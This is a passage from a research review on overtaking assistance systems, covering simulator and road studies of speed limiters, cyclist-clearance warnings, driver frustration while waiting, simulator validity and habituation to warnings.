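Speed limiters are relevant here because many drivers speed while they overtake. In *Results of Simulator Experiments*, Jamson, Chorlton and colleagues (2007) tested 32 people at the University of Leeds with a limiter that held the car to the 60 mph (97 km/h) limit. Drivers could not switch it off, and it was active on half of the overtaking stretches.

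Most of the stretches had an extra lane for overtaking, 150, 200 or 350 metres long, because people find it hard to judge oncoming cars on a simulator screen. Hatched markings closed off the end of each lane, and Jamson and colleagues treated driving onto them as a stand-in for a close call with an oncoming car.

On the stretches with an extra lane, drivers tried to overtake 102 times with the limiter and 152 times without it, counting each driver once per stretch. Yet they ran onto the hatching about as often, 42 times with the limiter and 43 without, and stayed there about a second longer with it on. The share of attempts that ended on the hatching therefore rose from 28% to 41%, which offset the one-third fall in attempts, so by this measure the overtaking risk per trip hardly changed.

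Drivers also cut in more sharply. They returned to their lane about 9 metres in front of the car they had passed, compared with 39 metres without the limiter. (The degrees of freedom suggest that this comparison covers only nine drivers, presumably those who overtook on every kind of stretch.)

The difference in speed explains most of this. The cars ahead were doing 55 mph, so a driver limited to 60 mph gained only 2.2 metres a second. Gaining 20 metres, barely enough to pass and pull back in, would take 9 seconds and 240 metres of road, which is more than two of the three lane lengths allowed for. Without the limiter, drivers reached an average of 72 mph, at which the same gain takes under 3 seconds. Drivers with the limiter misjudged how much road they needed once they could no longer speed. This is behavioural adaptation but not risk compensation, because they were not taking more risk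 as a result of feeling safer.

*Could Intelligent Speed Adaptation make overtaking unsafe?* (Jamson, Chorlton and Carsten, 2012) compares this limiter with one that drivers could switch off. Twenty-six people tried both, about two months apart. With the compulsory limiter they made 78 attempts to overtake, down from 120 without it, and the number of overtakings they completed without touching the hatching fell by 59%. The voluntary limiter made little difference to the number of attempts (114, compared with 117 without it) because drivers switched it off on about 70% of the overtaking stretches. The two accounts come from the same project and probably share drivers, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

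The voluntary limiter is a better guide than the compulsory one to how drivers would respond to an overtaking assistant, which also leaves the decision to them. In both Leeds and Louisiana, people ignored the system's advice when it would have kept them from passing. Drivers rated the compulsory limiter as more useful than the voluntary one but still found it frustrating to drive with. Jamson and colleagues proposed combining the compulsory limiter with Hegeman's overtaking assistant, so that drivers who could not speed would at least know which gaps were long enough.

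### More room for cyclists

The most encouraging result comes from a warning about side clearance. In *Driving simulator evaluation of an advance warning system for safe cyclist overtaking*, Brijs, Mauriello and colleagues (2021) had 48 people overtake cyclists on a simulated two-lane rural road at Hasselt University in Belgium. A windscreen display showed a car and a cyclist with an arrow between them. The arrow started green. As the car drew close, the arrow turned orange with a beep if the driver was leaving less than 1.5 metres, and red with a double beep if the driver was leaving less than 1 metre.

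With the warning, average clearance grew from 1.46 to 1.76 metres. It grew by 0.43 metres when the cyclist kept to the edge of the road, by 0.34 when the cyclist swerved towards the middle of the lane, and by 0.14 when two cyclists rode side by side (p = 0.096). Drivers did not respond to the extra safety by driving faster. Their speed averaged 76.5 km/h without the warning and 76.1 with it, on a road with a 70 km/h limit.

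Mauriello, Brijs and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of an advanced driver-assistance system to improve safety of cyclists overtaking*, broke down the same experiment by age and sex. Without the warning, drivers over 35 left 1.49 metres and those aged 18 to 25 left 1.82. With it, every age group left about 1.87. Those who had left the least room changed the most, as one would expect if the warning taught drivers what 1.5 metres looks like. (The overall averages differ from those in the 2021 paper, perhaps because Mauriello and colleagues measured clearance at the moment when the passing car pushed hardest on the cyclist through the air.)

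Everyone did the drive without the warning first, which weakens the result. By the second drive, people had seen a cyclist swerve in front of them three times, and that alone could have led them to leave more room. The experiment also measured only speed and clearance from the cyclist. The lanes were 3 metres wide, so a car 1.8 metres wide that leaves 1.5 metres beside a cyclist is already partly in the oncoming lane. Moving further out protects the cyclist but gives an oncoming driver less space, so a complete test would also measure the gap to oncoming traffic.

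### Newer trials

Apart from the 2025 experiment, no trial published since 2024 appears to have tested a warning about overtaking into oncoming traffic. In *Impact of Driver Age and Behavior on the Effectiveness of ADAS*, Usama, Al-Wathinani and colleagues (2025) returned to cyclists on rural roads, using a simulator to study how drivers' age and behaviour affect how well assistance works.

*Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) describes a system that does more than warn, because the driver and the car steer together. Thirteen people followed a truck at 70 km/h in a simulator and tried to pass it. Sometimes the oncoming lane was empty, sometimes a car was far enough away for them to pass, and sometimes it was so close that they had to give up at once. The researchers rated shared steering safer and more acceptable than conventional partial automation. But they compared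 two kinds of automation and told drivers to cover as much distance as possible, which rewards overtaking, so the result gives little idea of how the system would change the risks an unaided driver chooses to take.

### The results side by side

Waiting is the outcome with the least evidence. A dash in this table means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Overtakings | Margins | Waiting |
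|---|---|---|---|
| Hegeman's group, red and green sign, 24 drivers | No significant change | Little effect if the threshold leaves over 3 s | – |
| Hegeman, Tapani and Hoogendoorn, simulated traffic, 8 s threshold | More | Under 3 s to oncoming cars | Shorter |
| The same simulation, 11 s threshold | Similar or slightly more | At least 3 s to oncoming cars | Similar or slightly shorter |
| Ishak and colleagues, "do not pass" warning, 12 drivers | No clear change | No significant change to oncoming cars; longer headway before pulling out | No clear change |
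| Jamson and colleagues, compulsory speed limiter, 26 drivers | 35% fewer attempts | Closer to the overtaken car | – |
| Brijs and colleagues, cyclist warning, 48 drivers | Fixed by the design | 0.30 m more beside the cyclist | – |
| Bauske and Fleig, warning icon, 25 people recruited, 19 analysed | About the same | Same median sight distance ratio | Longer |

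## Would drivers go on waiting on real roads?

The 19 drivers in Bauske and Fleig's experiment waited longer with the warnings, but they were not really travelling anywhere and could not get hurt. They drove for 21 minutes with each display, and most of their waits lasted less than 40 seconds. A driver who owned the assistant might spend ten minutes behind a motorhome on the way to work, several times a week, for years.

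### Does a long wait lead to shorter gaps?

Many drivers and engineers believe that people stuck behind a slow vehicle become frustrated and then overtake dangerously. If so, an assistant that makes people wait longer could cause some of the dangerous passes it is meant to prevent.

The belief is widely held, but there is little evidence for it. *Experimental and stated preference study of the factors that influence driver frustration* (Kinnear, Helman and colleagues, 2014) describes a literature review for Transport Scotland that found only one study of frustration and overtaking behaviour. In that study, Kaub (1990) found that drivers on an American road accepted more risk when overtaking as traffic grew heavier, but did not measure frustration itself. Simulations by Pollatschek and Polus also suggest that delay makes at least some drivers accept more risk.

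The group reported its own experiment in *An experimental study of factors associated with driver frustration and overtaking intentions* (2015). In it, 183 people from around Perth and Inverness, at either end of a long stretch of Scotland's A9 road, watched simulated clips from a driver's viewpoint. The clips covered every combination of the speed of the queue ahead, its length, its share of lorries and the opportunities to overtake. After each clip, participants wrote down how frustrated they would feel and how likely they would be to try to overtake.

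Slower and longer queues made people more frustrated, but more frustration did not always go with a stronger intention to overtake. The researchers also sorted people by their attitudes into low, medium and high risk groups, and found that frustration among the higher-risk drivers depended more on the situation. That is a problem for an overtaking assistant, because the drivers it most needs to hold back may be the ones most annoyed by a longer wait.

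People watching a clip can only say what they would do, and nobody in the experiment was really late. Two older studies that Kinnear and colleagues describe suggest that frustration is usually mild. Australians who watched films of city traffic became more frustrated when it was slow, but their frustration grew little over time. In New Zealand, researchers asked what drivers would pay to avoid the frustration of being stuck, and the average was 3.5 New Zealand cents per vehicle for each kilometre of passing opportunity. A few drivers could still be furious even though the average is small.

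The most direct evidence about gaps comes from a 2009 simulator study by Farah, Bekhor and Polus. *Modeling Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Rural Highways* (Dyre, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) reports that drivers in that study who had spent longer behind a slow vehicle finished overtaking with a shorter time to collision. This fits the frustration theory, but the study did not assign drivers to long or short waits. Drivers who met only short gaps would have waited longer and then had to settle for a short one, which could also explain the result. Cautious drivers also wait longer, though, which should have had the opposite effect.

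The results of Dyre and colleagues' own simulator experiment are harder to reconcile with Kaub's. When oncoming traffic was denser, drivers overtook less, particularly in short gaps. They made the riskier passes when oncoming traffic was light.

Traffic engineers disagree about whether waiting changes the gap a driver will accept at a junction. Some models give each driver a fixed critical gap, while others let it vary with waiting time. Polus, Shiftan and Shmueli-Lazar (2005) studied this question at roundabouts in *Evaluation of the Waiting-Time effect on Critical Gaps at Roundabouts*. Even a clear answer for roundabouts would not settle the question for overtaking, because a misjudged gap at a roundabout is rarely fatal.

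Trucks probably make the wait worse. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Overtaking automated truck platoons*, cite studies in which drivers felt more hesitant and frustrated when preparing to overtake a truck than a car, yet were more willing to do it. Dyre and Abdel-Rahim (2014), in *Improving Passing Lane Safety and Efficiency for Alaska's Rural Non-divided Highways*, found that 20 people in a simulator passed trucks about as often as cars. The 13 who passed both passed trucks about 3 mph faster (p = 0.051). They passed in an extra lane with no oncoming traffic in it, so the result is evidence about urgency but tells us little about the gaps in oncoming traffic that drivers would accept.

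Drivers can be frustrated without driving dangerously. After average-speed cameras went up on the A9, police detected 298 speeding offences in three months, compared with 2,493 in the same months a year earlier, according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper. In a survey, people who tended to speed were the most likely to report more frustration, while a motoring organisation's policy director said there were fewer risky manoeuvres. But drivers caught speeding by a camera can be fined, while those who ignore a warning icon face no penalty.

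Frustration therefore probably reduces the benefit of a warning without making the warning harmful for most drivers. The benefit should shrink most on roads where the next good view is far ahead, and among drivers who already take risks.

### Does it help to know when the next chance is coming?

If frustration comes partly from not knowing how long the wait will last, a sign or display that gives the distance to the next safe place to overtake should help. Road authorities already do this for passing lanes, which are short stretches with an extra lane. NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, has one sign for rural roads that gives the distance to the next passing lane in kilometres, and another that must stand exactly 400 metres before the lane begins. At 80 km/h, the second gives drivers 18 seconds' notice.

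A highways official in Saskatchewan, Canada, told West Central Online that signs giving the distance to the next passing lane tend to limit aggressive driving. This is an experienced person's opinion, not backed by data. Drivers seem to want the information. In *Analyzing Driver Behavior in Passing Zones with Differential Speed Limits*, Abaza (2017) analysed answers from 465 people who knew Alaska's Seward Highway. Respondents reported more stress behind slower vehicles and generally wanted more notice of passing lanes, especially of where the lanes begin.

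The closest experiments, by Dyre and Abdel-Rahim, compared ten arrangements of signs and road markings at passing lanes. They did not vary how early drivers learned about the next lane, and they did not allow participants to overtake in the oncoming lane. So the best evidence that showing the distance helps people wait is still the 2025 simulator result, in which drivers followed for longer with the distance display than without an assistant, though not significantly longer than with the plain icon.

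The effect probably depends on the distance shown to the next passing lane. At 80 km/h, a driver who reads "2 km" has to wait a minute and a half, while one who reads "8 km" has to wait six minutes and may decide to pass now. Dyre and Abdel-Rahim report that several fatal and severe head-on crashes in Alaska happened just after the end of a passing lane, where many drivers still want to pass. Some of those drivers may have tried to pass because they knew the next lane was far away, though heavy traffic could explain the crashes equally well.

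An announced passing lane also differs from the "next chance" on an overtaking assistant's display, because a driver can overtake in a passing lane regardless of oncoming traffic. Bauske and Fleig's display gave the distance to a stretch with enough view, where there might still be a stream of oncoming cars. Suppose a driver following at 80 km/h needs the road clear for 12 seconds, and oncoming cars arrive at random at 90 km/h. With 100 oncoming cars an hour, the road will be clear for long enough about half the time when the driver reaches the stretch. With 300 an hour, it will be clear about one time in seven. On a busy road, the driver would often wait for a chance that never came, and might soon stop waiting.

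Distance information should therefore lengthen waits on quiet roads with frequent good views. On busy or winding roads, it could have no effect or make drivers more impatient.

### What changes outside the simulator?

Simulated drivers are not necessarily reckless. Karimi, Bassani and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation into passing behavior at passing zones*, filmed a two-lane highway in Iran from a drone, then rebuilt the same road in a simulator in Turin with similar traffic. Fifty-four people took part, of whom 18 were Iranian and 36 Italian, and two did not finish. Karimi and colleagues compared 71 real passes with 88 simulated ones on the same two stretches. These are the averages:

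| | Real road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between oncoming vehicles in which the driver passed | 46 s | 64 s |
| Time until meeting the oncoming vehicle, when pulling out | 26 s | 21 s |
| Time to collision at the end of the pass | 12.6 s | 11.5 s |
| Duration of the pass | 7.7 s | 10.2 s |
| Speed of the passing car | 85 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Speed advantage over the car it passed | 18 km/h | 9 km/h |

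The differences were significant in the last three rows but not in the first three. Karimi and colleagues attribute the slower passes to their spacing of the simulated traffic, which left drivers too little room to build up speed before they reached the next car.

They conclude that simulators are suitable for studying overtaking. That seems fair for the kind of overtaking they studied, but the road was so quiet that most drivers finished with plenty of time to spare, and such passes reveal little about nerve. They do report that the closest passes, those with 3 seconds or less to spare, were more alike than the rest. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two things are the same. For the gap between oncoming vehicles, the p-value was 0.051, and if there was a real difference, drivers accepted shorter gaps on the road than in the simulator. (The drone's short flights may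 have missed some of the longest gaps.)

By contrast, Llorca and Farah had found a highly significant difference between how passes ended in a simulator and on Spanish roads, among passes that left less than 10 seconds to the oncoming car. Karimi and colleagues suggest that their own results were closer to real driving because they matched the real gaps and sight distances and used a more realistic cockpit. They also warn that researchers need to validate each simulator separately, and that their comparison does not cover illegal passes. An overtaking assistant matters most where the view is short, which is where road authorities tend to forbid passing.

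Simulator drivers know that the oncoming car can't hurt them, so they don't feel the fear of dying in a head-on crash, and they can follow the icon or defy it as an experiment. On real roads, drivers who are frightened enough to hang back already do most of the waiting that a warning would advise, so the warning should add less waiting there than in the simulator. A simulator also leaves out reasons to hurry, such as a ferry to catch, which makes waiting look easier than it is.

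The assistant could work better on real roads than in the simulator. Bauske and Fleig attributed the lack of improvement in the view to drivers who reached 128 km/h while passing, when their prototype allowed for at most 105 km/h. If real drivers pass more slowly, the predictions will be more accurate and the icon will go out in better places. But the two comparisons with real roads gave opposite results, with simulator drivers passing faster than real ones in Llorca and Farah's data and slower in Karimi's.

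Dyre and Abdel-Rahim concluded that the most promising change to a passing lane was a split speed limit, with 55 mph in the right lane and 65 mph in the left. It let drivers in the simulator pass about 2.5 more vehicles per passing lane. In summer 2016, Alaska's transport department tried the split limit for about a month on six passing lanes of the Seward Highway, and the simulator result reversed.

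Abaza found that passing became harder. Drivers did not want to travel at 55 mph, so they moved into the left lane. At one point in the longest lane that Abaza measured, the share of cars keeping right fell from 73% to 55%. In two of the three lanes with speed measurements, the speed difference between left and right shrank. More drivers also overtook on the wrong side.

The simulator experiment differed from the road trial in two ways. The extra passes in the simulator happened because vehicles in the right lane slowed down, which real drivers did not do. Dyre and Abdel-Rahim had also quizzed participants on the signs before the experiment and explained any they got wrong, while many drivers on the highway did not understand the new limits. The road trial was short, and drivers might have adjusted with time and publicity. Still, Bauske and Fleig also explained their display minutes before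 each drive, so their drivers probably understood it better than most buyers would.

### What happens after months of warnings?

Most participants in the 2025 study said they would almost never switch the assistant off, but they had used it for only 42 minutes. The six-week trials of headway and collision warnings were mostly encouraging, but the warnings were on for only three or four of those weeks. Nobody appears to have followed drivers with an overtaking warning for even that long.

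A driver who ignores the icon will usually get away with it. Suppose a road has 100 oncoming cars an hour, spaced at random and doing 90 km/h, or about 1.1 per kilometre. The driver is doing 105 km/h and passing a car doing 80, as in the earlier worked example, but draws level with only 190 metres of road in view instead of the necessary 340. Getting back in lane takes another 3.8 seconds, during which the overtaking car and an oncoming one would close 208 metres, so a hidden car would arrive too soon only if it was in the first 18 metres beyond the driver's view. The chance of that is about 2%.

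Someone who did this once every working day would have an even chance of going seven weeks without meeting such a car. By then, the driver would have seen the icon lit 34 times without meeting one. The warnings would all be correct by the system's standard, which assumes that a car may be coming, but they would feel like false alarms. Fuller's account of threat avoidance predicts that the driver will learn to ignore them.

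A warning can work despite errors. The 30 drivers who heard an imperfect headway warning still kept longer headways six months later. But dropping back by half a second barely delays a driver, while obeying an overtaking warning can delay them by minutes. Drivers therefore have more reason to test the overtaking icon than the headway buzzer.

Longer exposure can also help. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a month-long study by Muslim and Itoh in which people came to better understand and respond to a collision-avoidance system that adapted to the driver. But they also cite Reinmueller and colleagues, who found that drivers with an adaptive collision warning kept shorter times to collision. To heed an overtaking warning, drivers have to give up something they want, which neither of these systems required.

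Over months, the extra waiting would most likely fade, and fade fastest among drivers who overtake most boldly. Part of the benefit would last if some drivers learn from the icon which bends are too short, as drivers with headway warnings seem to have learned what a one-second gap looks like. Only a long trial on real roads could show whether the fading or the learning has the larger effect.

### Would drivers take a blank display as permission?

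Drivers who learn to ignore the icon are no safer than they were without it, and those who trust it too much could be less safe, because they might stop checking for oncoming cars when the display is blank.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios note that people monitor automation less when it is reliable. The American psychologists who studied this in the 1990s were mostly thinking of other machines, but drivers show similar habits. In a study by Miller and Boyle, drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they went back to steering themselves. One Australian whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed said of a parking sensor that "you can become used to the alarm" and get into trouble in a car without one.

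The same could happen with an overtaking assistant. A driver who has learned that no icon means the view is long enough to overtake may make the same assumption in a rental car without the assistant, where no icon appears on any bend.

Bauske and Fleig's drivers did not pull out sooner after the plain icon disappeared, which suggests that they did not take the blank display as a signal to go. But the researchers had just told them it wasn't one, and owners of ordinary cars get no such briefing. Many don't know everything their assistance systems do, and some don't realise their car has them, according to earlier research that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite.

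Experience might not correct a driver who takes a blank display to mean "no car coming", because on a quiet road the mistake is usually harmless. In the worked example, the driver needs about 670 metres clear of oncoming cars at the moment of pulling out to pass safely. With 20 oncoming cars an hour, the driver's belief would be right about six times in seven, but with 100 an hour it would be wrong slightly more than half the time. A driver could pick up the habit on empty winter roads and keep it in holiday traffic.

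Dyre and colleagues saw something similar without any display, when people who had met little oncoming traffic later made riskier passes. They suspect that drivers expect traffic in a passing zone to be the same as on the road before it. A blank display could strengthen that expectation when drivers most need to doubt it.

If this doubt is justified, the danger would be greater, and measuring following time would not reveal it. A driver who stops looking properly may wait just as long while the icon is lit, then overtake after a single glance.
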